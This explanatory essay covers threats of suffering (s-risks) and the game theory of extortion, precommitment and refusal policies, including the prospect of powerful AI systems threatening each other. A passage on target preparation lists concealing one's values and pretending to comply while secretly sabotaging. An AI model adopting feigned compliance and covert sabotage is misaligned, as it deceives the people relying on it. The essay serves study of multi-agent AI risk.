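# Precommitment and noninterventionist norms as defences against threats of suffering

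## What threats of suffering are, and why those who care about suffering are exposed

In a threat, one party (the threatener) says it will harm another (the target) unless the target meets a demand, even though doing the harm would also leave the threatener worse off. The threatener executes the threat if it does the harm after the target refuses. Most threats concern money, territory or physical safety, but some exploit the target's compassion. In these, the threatener says it will cause suffering, and the target cares about suffering no matter who undergoes it.

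Philosophers and AI researchers began studying threats of this kind because of s-risks (short for suffering risks), which are risks of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* sorts them by cause. Incidental s-risks are side effects, as when a civilisation runs on the forced labour of minds that can suffer. Natural s-risks, such as the suffering of wild animals on other planets, are ones nobody causes. Agential s-risks are caused deliberately, and they include executed threats. A sadistic dictator could bring one about, but so could two powerful AI systems with different goals, if they fail to reach a compromise and one creates suffering as a tactic, even though neither wants suffering for its own sake and both end up worse off.

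### Alice, Bob and the button

Tobias Baumann, who writes on s-risks, models a threat as a simple game in *Factors of extortion scenarios*. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice can press a button that destroys all of Bob's money but costs her $500. She threatens to press it unless he pays her $1,000.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
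| Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Bob refuses, Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and gets her nothing, so Bob may well doubt she'd do it. Her threat has to be credible, meaning that Bob has good reason to believe she'll follow through. She can make it credible by precommitment, which means binding one's later choices in advance through a device, a delegate, a reputation or a change in one's own goals. The economist Thomas Schelling, who brought the idea into the study of bargaining in the 1950s, gave the example of a general who burns the bridges behind his army so that nobody can doubt it will fight. Alice might wire her button to a timer that only a payment of $1,000 will stop. Bob can bind himself too, for instance by putting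 his money where he can't send it to anyone.

Judged by the payoffs alone, this is a mutually beneficial deal, because Bob pays $1,000, Alice leaves the button alone, and both do better than in the bottom row. Baumann distinguishes extortion from trade by comparing each with a default, which is roughly what each party would have done if it were simply pursuing its own interests. Trade leaves both parties better off than the default, whereas an extortionist threatens to make the other party worse off than the default. Retaliation also harms the other party, but only in response to something harmful or uncooperative that the other party did first. Baumann admits that the default is a vague notion. A law that punishes people for failing to help in an emergency is technically extortion if an egoist would by default have walked past, yet most people have reason to want such a law.

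### When the harm is suffering

In the button game, Bob can lose at most $10,000, and Alice needs some way to get at his money. Neither limit applies when he cares about suffering. *Convergence and Compromise* (Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) gives a version in which Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice doesn't care at all. She can threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless he hands over resources, even if he doesn't own the animals and never sees them. Whether or not he gives in, he will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never come along.

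People have tried this on a small scale, with little more than an animal, a website and the concern of strangers. In 2005 a site called SaveToby.com announced that a rabbit named Toby would be killed and eaten unless the site's owner received $50,000. The House Rabbit Society, an animal welfare group, considers it most likely a hoax. No rabbit appears to have died, though people evidently sent thousands of dollars. By 1 March 2005 the site was showing a total of $16,380.18, according to the fact-checking site Snopes, but the figure went up periodically to make it look as if donations were arriving, so it is poor evidence of how much came in. PayPal eventually closed the account. Imitators followed, including one who demanded a million euros to spare a rabbit called Bernd from being eaten at Easter.

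A man who threatens to hurt his rabbit has only one potential victim, but future threateners might have many more. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects that digital minds could one day exist in astronomical numbers, and some theories of consciousness, which remain controversial, imply that such minds could suffer. If so, anyone with enough computing power could create victims solely to use in threats.

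Suffering may also take fewer resources to produce than anything that would make up for it. Alice could instead threaten to destroy something Bob values, or to withhold some good she could easily do. In a footnote to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill judge those threats less worrying, because threatening to cause a specific harm generally gives more leverage for the same resources. In their example, executed threats take up 1 percent of all resources. If bad things and good things weigh equally, the future loses about two percentage points of its value, because one point of good is lost and one point of harm is added. If bad things weigh a hundred times as much, 100 units of bad outweigh the remaining 99 units of good, and the future is worse than nothing. Even if threats are never executed, people who care about the right things, and who may be less willing to threaten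 others, could lose most of what they own by giving in.

One objection is that a threat to torture simulated beings would not move a president, and *ASI Already Knows About Torture*, an essay in favour of discussing s-risks openly, points out that it wouldn't move most other people either. Even the few philosophers it might move have families, careers and bodies that a threatener could target more easily. This seems true of people today. It also helps explain why nobody extorts vegans as a class, since they are scattered and have no shared funds. The objection is weaker for a target that controls a great deal and has few private attachments, such as a government or an AI system built to prevent suffering. Threatening to make others suffer may be the most effective way to coerce such a target.

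### What makes extortion more or less likely

Baumann's rule of thumb about the stakes is that extortion works well only if the threatener has much to gain and little to lose, the target has little to gain by holding out and much to lose, and the threat hurts the target far more than the threatener. The button game meets all three conditions. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and to lose $500. By refusing, Bob saves $1,000 if she is bluffing and loses a further $9,000 if she isn't. Pressing the button hurts him twenty times as much as it hurts her, and the ratio could be far higher where the harm is suffering.

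A counterthreat can make extortion less attractive. Suppose Bob has his own button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his, and he is certain to press it if she presses hers. Pressing her button now costs Alice $2,500 in total and Bob $11,000 (he is allowed to go into debt). Her possible gain falls from twice her possible loss to two-fifths of it, and the damage ratio drops from 20 to 4.4. Baumann suspects that such retaliation, including legal prosecution, is one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare. But an arsenal of counterthreats can look just like an arsenal of threats, and using it may escalate the conflict. Counterthreats that create more suffering are also awkward for a target who cares only about suffering.

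The outcome of a threat then depends largely on who can commit and who can see the commitment. A threatener may carry out part of the threat to show that the rest will follow. A target may declare in public that she will never pay, so that paying would damage her reputation as well as cost her money. Better tools for commitment help both of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that the ability to make binding promises is a natural remedy for mistrust between AI agents, but also makes threats credible. Even a promise can serve extortion, since ransomware earns more when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's files after payment. Threats that can only be carried out in the distant future are harder to make credible, because the threatener has nothing to show in the meantime.

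Better prediction does not necessarily protect the target of a threat. Baumann considers the extreme case, in which two agents can read each other's source code and simulate each other perfectly, and finds no obvious solution even there. Alice might foresee Bob's refusal and drop the threat, but it is just as plausible that she visibly commits to pressing the button, and that Bob foresees this and gives in. Where only one side can predict the other, some have argued that the worse predictor has the advantage, because its opponent can verify its commitments and has to adapt to them.

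If Bob pays, others also learn that he gives in to threats, so he may end up losing far more than $1,000. If Alice presses the button, she makes her next threat more believable but frightens off people who might have traded with her. A mafia can gain respect by carrying out its threats, but Baumann expects, without being at all sure, that doing so harms the threatener's reputation in most settings. Extortion is also less profitable in a population where most people refuse and punish extortionists. Baumann distinguishes between condemning a particular threat because of what it would do and condemning extortion as such. Only condemnation of extortion as such protects people whose values are rare, which for now includes anyone who worries about simulated minds.

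The number of people involved can help or hinder a threatener. Suppose the button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten don't cooperate, Alice can threaten them one at a time, and Baumann suggests that ransomware may work like this. If they do cooperate, she has less to gain from any one of them and has to fear all ten. If she threatens everybody at once, each has a reason to hold out and hope that the others pay. There could also be several Alices, each outbidding the last with a more terrible threat. Nobody could satisfy them all, so one of them would probably press a button. But paying would protect Bob so little that refusing everyone would start to look sensible. For this reason, Baumann tentatively doubts that such auctions would work well.

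A target who expects to be threatened can prepare. She can hold her wealth in forms that are useless to an extortionist, such as knowledge. She can conceal what she cares about, if the threatener has no good way of finding out, or pretend to comply and secretly sabotage the result. She can form alliances in which each member promises to help punish anyone who threatens another. Extortion destroys value overall, so agents who don't know whether they will be threateners or targets have reason to support measures against it, though they also have reason to leave the work to others.

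### Whether caring about suffering creates more of it

If threats work on those who care about suffering, then caring gives others a motive to cause it. In an online discussion in 2017, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering. His reasoning was that most possible agents are indifferent to suffering and have no reason to produce large amounts of it, so the most likely reason for anyone to do so is that somebody else hates it. On this view, it is far from clear that someone concerned only with suffering should welcome humanity becoming another civilisation that hates it.

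Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for work on decision theory, found it just as plausible that these civilisations reduce total suffering, perhaps by stopping suffering that starts elsewhere or bargaining with others to prevent it. Dai had not thought about the question at length and distrusted any early answer. Dai thought it better to keep civilisation going until people understood ethics and decision theory well enough to get the answer right. Christiano agreed that even modest moral uncertainty could justify waiting, though not for someone already committed to a view on which only suffering counts.

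A defence against threats is worth having on either view. If Christiano is right about where s-risks come from, a defence that worked would remove most of the danger, and without one there would be a case for making fewer agents who care. Christiano named reducing our civilisation's vulnerability to extortion as the best direct measure against s-risks that came to mind, but rated it much less urgent than AI alignment. If Dai's more hopeful possibility is true, threats account for less of the suffering at stake. A defence would then protect the good that compassionate civilisations do, provided it didn't work by making them care less, because a civilisation that gives resources to extortionists has fewer left for helping anyone.

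The two disagreed less than this suggests. Christiano guessed that *mature* civilisations that hate suffering do reduce s-risks on balance. In his view, immature ones create much of the incentive to make threats and have almost no influence, whereas sane and mature ones would add very little incentive. Presumably this is because threatening them would gain the threatener little, which assumes that some defence works.

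One proposed defence is a refusal policy, in which a potential target precommits never to concede to threats, whatever the harm threatened, in the hope that threateners who expect a refusal will not threaten it. (The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* (2018) proposes a milder version, which gives the agent an extra goal that is harmless to lose, so that threats are aimed at that goal instead.) The other proposed defence is a noninterventionist norm, a shared rule that no civilisation acts on another's domain without its consent. Its supporters hope that under such a rule civilisations would not make threats, or would not carry them out.

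## How a commitment to refuse is meant to deter threats

Whether a refusal policy stops Alice from threatening Bob depends on the order in which they act. In the button game, Alice first decides whether to make a threat. If she does, Bob pays or refuses. If he refuses, Alice decides whether to press the button.

Game theorists solve a game like this backwards, starting from the last move. If Bob refuses, Alice can press the button and end with $9,500, or walk away with $10,000, so she walks away. Bob can predict this, so he refuses and keeps $10,000 rather than paying and ending with $9,000. Alice can work all of this out before making a threat, so she sees that it would gain her nothing.

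The same problem faces anyone who threatens to do something against their own interests. Schelling (1956) pointed out in *An Essay on Bargaining* that they have no incentive to carry out the threat, either before or after the other side acts, but they do have an incentive to bind themselves to carry it out. Once Alice has wired her button to the timer, she no longer has a last move. Bob must now choose between $9,000 and nothing, so he pays. The timer therefore never runs out, and Alice loses nothing by using it.

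Bob can protect himself if, before Alice sets the timer, he makes it impossible for himself to pay. Setting it would then cost her $500 and gain her nothing.

| Who binds themselves | What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Alice makes no threat, because Bob would refuse | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Only Alice | Alice sets the timer and Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
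| Bob, and Alice knows it | Alice makes no threat | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Both, neither knowing about the other | The timer runs out | $9,500 | $0 |

### When a threat pays

Alice will rarely be certain what Bob will do. Let p be the probability that he concedes, G what she gains if he does, and c what it costs her to carry out the threat. If she has bound herself, she comes out ahead on average when

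pG > (1 − p)c, which is the same as p > c / (G + c).

Here Alice gains $1,000 (G) if Bob pays and loses $500 (c) if he refuses, so she should threaten him only if she thinks the chance p that he'll pay is better than one in three. If she sees and believes Bob's policy of refusing, p falls to zero and a threat would only lose her $500. The lecture text *Credible Commitments* contrasts threats, which cost their maker something when they fail, with promises, which do so when they succeed.

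The threshold depends heavily on the cost of doing the harm. If Bob has the counterthreat described earlier, which raises Alice's cost to $2,500, she needs about a 71 percent chance that he'll pay. If the harm costs her only $10, she needs about a 1 percent chance. Threats of suffering may be very cheap to carry out, in which case Bob would have to convince Alice that he is almost certain to refuse.

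The cost c must also be net of anything Alice gains by carrying out the threat. *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, an online essay, imagines a blackmailer with twenty targets who wants one of them to resist, because publishing that person's photographs will scare the other nineteen into complying. Here c may be negative, and the threat is then worth making even if this target is sure to refuse. It stops being worth making if all twenty have visibly committed to refusing, because publishing the photographs would no longer scare anyone else into complying.

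All this assumes that Alice really will press the button. If she is bluffing, she loses nothing if Bob refuses, so the threat is worth trying as long as he might believe it enough to pay. Paying costs him $1,000 for certain, while refusing costs him $10,000 if she presses the button, so he does better to pay if he thinks the chance that she will press it is above one in ten.

Threats that look irrational can succeed. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture delivered in 1959, describes a game in which the victim resists or complies and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes the victim. Punishing would leave the threatener worse off, so the threat has what Ellsberg called a built-in implausibility. The threatener can overcome this by making an irrevocable commitment to punish, by staking something that would be lost by not punishing, by making the victim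 unsure what would be rational, or by seeming irrational. Actually being irrational also works, and Ellsberg gave Hitler as an example.

InvestSMART's *The art of blackmail* (2013), a column by the economics writer Tim Harford, illustrates the lecture with a robbery from December 1958. An elderly woman put a glass of colourless liquid on a bank counter, with a note saying it was acid and she would throw it at the teller unless she got money. The teller might have reasoned that throwing it would gain her nothing but a longer prison sentence. But robbing a bank with a glass of acid was already unusual behaviour, and the teller filled the bag. When she was caught at a second robbery, her glass held tap water.

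### How a target can bind itself

Schelling says in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he came to the idea of commitment as a graduate student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then spent five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, where he repeatedly saw commitment in practice. Most of his examples concern people who improve their position by losing an ability that looks useful.

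The most direct method is to make payment impossible. Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, suggests that someone might escape extortion by getting his assets legally impounded, or by breaking the hand he signs cheques with. Time locks on bank vaults work the same way. Some trucks carried notices that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. The notice matters as much as the lock, because a robber who doesn't know about the lock may still attack the driver.

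A target can also make itself hard to contact or monitor. A kidnapper who can't contact the family can't collect a ransom, so Schelling suggested a law that would immediately confine all the victim's interested friends and relatives, though he called the idea "perhaps impractical". The secret ballot protects voters similarly, because a voter who can't prove how she voted can't show that she obeyed a threat, so any punishment would be random.

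Other devices leave payment possible but penalise it. Schelling mentions that English law once treated paying off coastal pirates as a serious crime. Pirates would have had less reason to expect payment under such a law, so it was less cruel to victims than it looks. Bob could arrange a similar penalty privately by signing a contract to pay a third party if he ever gives in.

Once Alice's timer is running, refusing costs Bob $10,000, while paying her costs him $1,000 plus the forfeit, so he will hold out only if the forfeit is more than $9,000. Alice could also bind herself with a forfeit, owed if she fails to press the button after a refusal, and hers would need to be only a little over $500. Schelling analyses a game in which each player wants to threaten the other, and shows that if the available penalty is large enough to bind only one of them, that player wins. Bob needs a larger penalty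 than Alice does, and the penalty he needs grows with the threatened harm. A target threatened with the torture of millions would need a penalty it considered worse than their torture, while the threatener's penalty would still only have to exceed the cost of torturing them.

The other party to a contract can also release Bob from it. Schelling imagines a house buyer who bets $5,000 that he won't pay more than $16,000. The seller can offer the person who took the bet a modest sum to cancel it. Bob would gladly make such an offer himself once the timer was running. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation would cost too much.

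Bob might instead hand the decision to a delegate whose instructions nobody can change in time, but then the delegate's own incentives matter. The teller in the 1958 robbery was a poor delegate for the bank because refusing meant risking injury to their own face to protect the bank's money. Banks responded to such robberies with locks and alarms that their staff could not override.

People who expect to face many similar demands have a reputational reason to keep a commitment to refuse. "If I did it for you I'd have to do it for everyone else" is a good excuse because it's often true. A target who expects to be threatened only once has little reputation at stake. Reputation also works only if outsiders learn both that the target vowed to refuse and whether he kept his word, so an extortionist who offers to keep the payment secret is also offering him a way out of his commitment.

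Finally, Bob could change what he wants. Schelling had heard that patients in mental hospitals often seem to cultivate values that make them less susceptible to disciplinary threats, such as carelessness about injury. A target that cares about suffering could become harder to threaten by caring less, but then it would also do less to prevent suffering. Or it could come to hate conceding more than it hates the threatened harm. It would still care about the victims, but if a threat came anyway, it would have to let them suffer.

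### What counts as a threat

To refuse every threat, Bob needs a way to recognise one. If his definition is too broad, he will turn down good deals and ignore real dangers. If it is too narrow, extortionists will word their demands to get around it.

Warnings are fairly easy to distinguish from threats. In Schelling's terms, someone gives a warning when he announces what he would have reason to do anyway, such as calling the police on a trespasser. Saying he will shoot the trespasser is a threat, because he would presumably rather not do it. Bob gains nothing by committing to ignore warnings, since the other party will act whether or not Bob can be influenced.

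Offers are harder to distinguish from threats. A test by the philosopher Hillel Steiner, discussed in *Coercive Offers*, compares how well the target does by accepting the proposal (a), by rejecting it (b), and if nobody had made it (n). The proposal is an offer if a is better than b and b equals n, and a threat if n is better than a and a is better than b. Alice's demand is a threat by this test, because Bob gets $9,000 by accepting and nothing by rejecting, and would have had $10,000 if she had made no demand. If a is better than n and n is better than b, Steiner calls the proposal a "throffer", as when Alice offers a fair price for Bob's car and adds that she'll press the button if he won't sell. *Coercive Offers* objects that the test leaves out bad offers, which are still offers even though the target does better by rejecting them.

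The bigger difficulty is deciding what would have happened without the proposal. Robert Nozick's essay "Coercion" (1969) took the normal course of events as the baseline. As the university handout *Coercion* (2026) explains, this makes a proposal a threat when it would leave the other person worse off for acting in a certain way than she would normally be. According to *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*, most philosophical work on coercion since then has focused on the person coerced and typically relies on a similar baseline. But what is normal can change, and Harry Frankfurt objected that a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off than before, yet is only making them a poorer offer.

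Whether a proposal counts as a threat or an offer can depend on the baseline it is compared with. *The Game Theory of Blackmail*, a forum post, considers someone who agrees to a deal and then threatens to call it off unless the other side pays more. Suppose Alice agrees to sell Bob a boat for $1,000, and the boat is worth $3,000 to him. She then says she'll cancel unless he pays $1,500. If the baseline is no sale, Bob gains $1,500 by accepting and loses nothing by rejecting, so this is an offer. If the baseline is the agreed sale, he was already $2,000 ahead, and Alice is threatening to take that away. If Bob refuses threats but accepts offers that benefit him, he would buy the boat under the first baseline and give it up under the second.

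Some philosophers settle such cases by asking what people have a right to, although *Coercive Wage Offers* notes that not everyone who wants a moral baseline would set it by prior rights alone. The legal scholar Mitchell Berman starts from the rule that it's usually permissible to threaten whatever it's permissible to do. This rule separates bargaining from extortion, but he makes an exception for blackmail, where the threat can be wrong even though the threatened act is allowed. A moral test also requires some agreement about morality, since a threatener who sees nothing wrong with making animals suffer may sincerely believe he is bargaining.

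Contributors to the online forum LessWrong have been arguing about how to define blackmail and extortion for more than a decade. The forum's *Blackmail / Extortion* page lists a post called "Countess and Baron attempt to define blackmail, fail". In one example from these debates, a neighbour plays loud music and will turn it down for $10. He is offering a trade if he simply likes it loud, but it is extortion if he plays it only so that people will pay him to stop. The noise and the price are the same in both cases, but the extortionist would have had no reason to make noise if nobody could pay him.

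This seems the right question for a refusal policy, because refusing can deter only harm that depends on the hope of payment. In the boat example, if Alice has another buyer willing to pay $1,400, she would cancel the sale even if she knew Bob would never pay more than $1,000, so he should consider her new price. If she has no other buyer, he should refuse. But Bob may not know whether there is another buyer, and Alice has an incentive to invent one. She could also start mistreating animals now, hoping that by the time she asks for money it will look like something she does anyway.

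A commitment to refuse needs a separate exception for deserved punishment. A thief who vows never to give in to threats will still go to prison, because the state has other reasons to lock him up, such as deterring other thieves. But between two parties with no state above them, a commitment to ignore punishment might deter even deserved punishment. Schelling's best defence against a threat, doing the forbidden thing before anyone can make the threat, helps an invader as well as a victim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* recounts Hobbes's argument that, without fear of some coercive power, whoever keeps his side of a bargain first has no assurance that the other will follow. If nobody could deter Bob from cheating, few people would want to deal with him. He therefore has reason to exempt proportionate penalties for harm he does first, though an extortionist may then claim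 that her demand is such a penalty.

### What has to be true for refusal to deter

Even a clearly defined commitment deters only people who know about it. Schelling imagines a society in which the words "cross my heart" are absolutely binding, but people have to bargain by letter. Each side may sign a final demand before the other's letter arrives, and then neither can back down.

Alice must also believe Bob's commitment. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that a target has an interest in signalling that she won't give in, whatever her real policy is, so a rational threatener should respond only to signals that are hard to fake. At the original stakes, Bob has to persuade Alice that there is at least a two-in-three chance he'll refuse.

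Bob must commit to refusing before the threatener commits to her threat. Schelling remarks that "it does no good to be incredulous, or out of town" when the messenger brings a threat that already binds its maker. If the timer is already running when Bob throws away his chequebook, he only guarantees that he will lose everything.

Bob's commitment also has to hold after Alice sets the timer. If she makes a mistake and sets it anyway, Bob will want to pay, because $9,000 is better than nothing. But if Alice expects him to give in at that point, his commitment won't deter her.

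Lastly, Alice must not want the harm for its own sake. If spite makes pressing the button worth $400 to her, her net cost falls to $100, and she'll threaten Bob if she thinks the chance he'll pay is better than one in eleven. If pressing it is worth more than $500 to her, she would press it even knowing that Bob would never pay.

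## What uncertainty does to a commitment to refuse

If Alice were certain to learn of Bob's commitment, believe it and be deterred by it, refusing would cost him nothing. In practice, some threateners will carry out their threats anyway, and each will cost him $10,000 instead of the $1,000 he could have paid. Whether he should commit depends on how often threats would still be carried out and how often he would otherwise have to pay.

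### When refusing beats paying

Suppose everyone knows that Bob pays, and n threateners therefore approach him, each demanding D. He loses nD in total. If he binds himself to refuse, most of them stay away, but there is some chance r that one of them carries out a threat and does him harm H. His average loss is then rH. Refusing is better when

rH < nD, which is the same as r < nD/H.

Here the demand, D, is $1,000 and the harm, H, is $10,000. If paying would attract one threat, refusal has to bring the chance of an executed threat below 10 percent. If paying would attract five threats, the chance only has to be below 50 percent. If the harm is instead a million times worse than the demand, and paying would attract one threat, the chance has to be below one in a million.

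When only money is at stake, greed tends to keep the ratio of H to D small. If Alice knows that Bob will pay whenever paying is cheaper, she has no reason to stop at $1,000. She can demand $9,999, and then he does better to refuse unless she is almost certain to carry out the threat. But she can't demand more than he owns. A target that cares about suffering may consider the threatened harm far worse than losing everything it has, and the threatener can keep threatening more victims after the demand has reached that limit. The ratio can therefore grow without bound, and the larger it gets, the less risk a refuser can accept.

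This calculation treats payment as safe. Suppose instead that each time Bob pays, there is a chance q that the harm happens anyway, because the threatener cheats or because a second one turns up whom Bob can't afford to pay. Refusing is then better when

r < n(D/H + q).

If H is a million times D, paying attracts five threats, and payment fails 1 percent of the time, then refusing is better as long as r is below about 5 percent. When the harm is very large, the size of the demand hardly matters, and the target should choose whichever policy leads to fewer executed threats.

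### Commitments the threatener can't see clearly

Several things can go wrong with a refusal policy, and r is roughly the sum of their probabilities. The simplest is that the threatener never hears of the policy. If this is true of one threatener in fifty, it adds about 2 percent to r. Bob can tolerate that, but a target facing the million-to-one ratio can't.

Even a slight chance that the other side will misunderstand a commitment can remove the reason for making it. In *Commitment and observability in games*, Bagwell (1995) found that the advantage of moving first disappears if the other side's view of the move is even slightly unreliable.

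The argument can be restated for the button game. Suppose Bob can hire a lawyer for $10 to bind him to refuse, and Alice then gets a report on whether he has done so, which is right 99 percent of the time. Game theorists look for an equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies such that neither player would gain by changing theirs alone. Consider first only pure strategies, which involve no randomising. If there were an equilibrium in which Bob always hires the lawyer, Alice would be certain that he was bound. On getting a report that he wasn't, she would conclude that the report was mistaken and leave him alone. But then Bob could skip the lawyer and save $10, because she would ignore the correct report as well. So Bob doesn't bind himself, Alice threatens him whatever the report, and he pays. The same reasoning applies if the report is right 99.9999 percent of the time. (If binding were free,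 there would also be an equilibrium in which Bob binds himself and Alice never threatens, but he would gain nothing by binding.)

Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this depends on ruling out randomised strategies. They showed that when the noise is small, Bagwell's game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the outcome with perfect observation. The button game also has one, in which Bob hires the lawyer about 99.5 percent of the time. Alice never threatens after a report that he is bound, and threatens about 1.1 percent of the time after a report that he isn't. Because Bob occasionally skips the lawyer, a report that he isn't bound is right about one time in three, the rate at which a threat breaks even for Alice. Her occasional threats make skipping the lawyer cost Bob as much on average as hiring one. He loses about $11 in this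 equilibrium, compared with $1,000 in the other.

The better equilibrium exists only if the report is wrong no more than 9 percent of the time. Above that rate, Bob would suffer so many mistaken threats after binding himself that binding wouldn't be worth it. In general, the error rate has to be below about D/(D + H), so a target facing a harm H a million times the demand D needs a signal that is wrong less than once in a million times. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) analyses a market game with milder stakes. The corresponding equilibrium in that game exists at error rates of up to 25 percent, and people who played it for money mostly ended up near the commitment outcome.

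Theory alone doesn't settle which equilibrium to expect. Van Damme and Hurkens's method for choosing between equilibria picks the one where commitment works. Critics object that the method is unusual because it rejects an equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by deviating, and picks one in which both are indifferent. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, extended the analysis to any number of players. They found that, except in specially constructed games, at least one of the outcomes that rational players could reach with perfect observation survives when observation is slightly noisy.

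Looking may also cost something. According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, if the second player has to pay even a small amount to observe the first player's move, many standard games have the same outcome as if the move were invisible. If Alice is sure what she will find, she won't pay to look, and if she never looks, Bob has no reason to bind himself. The same paper found that commitment regains its value if the players are less than perfectly rational. Pelosse (2024), in *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous*, found that contests in which the second player can buy a more or less precise view have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. A target can avoid this problem by making its commitment free to check and hard to miss, like the notices on the trucks with locks their drivers couldn't open.

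### Commitments the threatener doubts

Even a threatener who has heard Bob's vow may not believe that he'll keep it. Bob could convince later threateners by refusing early threats, despite the great harm that results. Game theorists have studied this kind of reputation mainly through a puzzle about shops called the chain-store paradox.

Selten (1974), in *The Chain Store Paradox*, considered a chain with branches in a series of towns, say twenty, with one potential rival in each. The rivals decide in turn whether to enter the market. If one does, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts both. In the last town there are no later rivals to scare off, so the chain will share the market, and the last rival will enter. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore have no effect on the twentieth, so the chain will share there too. The same argument works back to the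 first town, so every rival enters. Yet it seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals to scare off the rest. Selten called this a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game-theoretical reasoning. The same problem arises for a target that vows to refuse twenty threats in a row.

Kreps and Wilson showed in *Reputation and Imperfect Information* (1982) that a small doubt about the chain's motives is enough to stop the unravelling. In one of their examples, the rivals think there is a one-in-ten chance that the chain is tough, meaning that it prefers a price war to sharing the market. A rival enters if it thinks the chance of a price war is below one half.

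With more than four rivals to come, even a soft chain would fight, because giving in once would prove that it was soft, and all the others would then enter. Knowing this, the rivals stay out. When four are left, a soft chain would sometimes give in, but too rarely to make entry worthwhile. When three are left, a soft chain would fight only a third of the time. Including the chance that the chain is tough, the probability of a price war is 40 percent, so the rival enters. If the chain does fight, the next rival raises its estimate of the probability that the chain is tough from one in ten to one in four, and is then indifferent between entering and staying out.

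Even if rivals initially think there is only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the chain is tough, they stay out whenever more than ten encounters remain. In a companion analysis published in 1982, the economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts showed that the chain may fight to protect its reputation even when every rival knows it is soft, provided the rivals aren't sure that the others know it.

This is encouraging for refusal policies, but Bob faces different stakes. In Kreps and Wilson's main case, deterring one later rival is worth more than a price war costs. Refusing costs Bob $9,000 more than paying, and each later threatener he deters saves him only $1,000, so he needs to deter at least ten to come out ahead. Kreps and Wilson report that reputation still works with such stakes if enough encounters remain. They also give a condition for a chain that values future profits less than present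 ones. If we read the discount factor as the chance that each threat would be followed by another, the condition requires that chance to be above 90 percent for Bob. In general, it has to be above 1 − D/H, which is 99.9999 percent when the harm is a million times the demand. A target that expects only one enormous threat in its lifetime therefore can't use reputation to justify refusing it.

The reason threateners suspect the target of being tough also matters. Milgrom and Roberts suggested that a chain might be tough because it had precommitted itself, for instance by giving its managers contracts that reward them for fighting. Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, asked whether a rational chain would choose to do this. In their model, the chain has a small chance of being able to bind itself to a plan for all the towns, and rivals see the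 plan with a slight chance of error. They found that every rival enters and the chain never fights.

Adolph and Wolfstetter's proof starts with the last town where a bound chain plans to fight. An unbound chain would give in there, because fighting could no longer deter anyone. Until then it would have imitated the bound chain, so the rival has learned nothing, still thinks the chain is probably unbound, and enters. But a chain that foresaw this would not have planned to fight in that town, and the same reasoning applies to any other town that might have been the last. They acknowledge that they exclude commitments to randomise, which might restore the value of commitment, as in van Damme and Hurkens's reply to Bagwell. Still, their result suggests that a reputation is more robust if it rests on a suspicion that the target simply hates giving in than if it rests on a suspicion that the target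 has calculated the benefits of seeming to.

### Threateners who can't be deterred

Some threateners will go ahead even though Bob has committed to refuse. One may have bound itself before he did, so it goes ahead however firmly it expects a refusal. Another may misjudge him, especially if the threat takes so little effort to carry out that even a slight doubt about his resolve makes it worth trying. If Bob then holds firm, he suffers the full harm.

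Sandler and Arce (2003) note in *Terrorism & game theory* that a fanatical group may take hostages even if it believes the government won't negotiate, because a failed mission can still advertise its cause or make martyrs of its members.

A sadist who would hurt the hostages even after receiving the ransom adds as much risk to paying as to refusing, so he gives the target no reason to pay. A fanatic who would release the hostages for a ransom, but is also content to kill them, is much worse for a refusal policy, because the policy doesn't deter him and payment would have prevented the harm. If one potential threatener in twenty is like this fanatic, r can't fall below about 5 percent.

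Such threateners also make ordinary ones harder to deter. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, a chain faces the same rival repeatedly, and each is unsure of the other's motives. Some rivals would rather enter than stay out even if they were sure of a price war. An ordinary rival can pretend to be one of these by continuing to enter, since staying out even once would give it away. A soft chain keeps fighting to seem tough. Both lose money in each round, and each gives in with only a small probability, hoping that the other is about to. If at least one of them is bluffing, one eventually backs down, but they may fight many rounds first, each of which corresponds to a threat carried out against the target.

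### Targets who break their word

The last contribution to r comes from the target. Suppose Alice has bound herself to press the button if Bob refuses, and knows the probability that he will keep his vow. As before, she threatens him if the chance that he'll pay is above one in three.

| Chance that Bob refuses | Does Alice threaten him? | Bob's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | Yes | $1,000 |
| 30% | Yes | $3,700 |
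| 60% | Yes | $6,400 |
| 70% | No | $0 |
| 100% | No | $0 |

Bob does worst if he would usually refuse to pay but is not quite resolute enough to deter the threat. If he would refuse 70 percent of the time, but Alice wrongly estimates 60 percent and threatens him, he loses $7,300 on average, over seven times what someone who always pays would lose.

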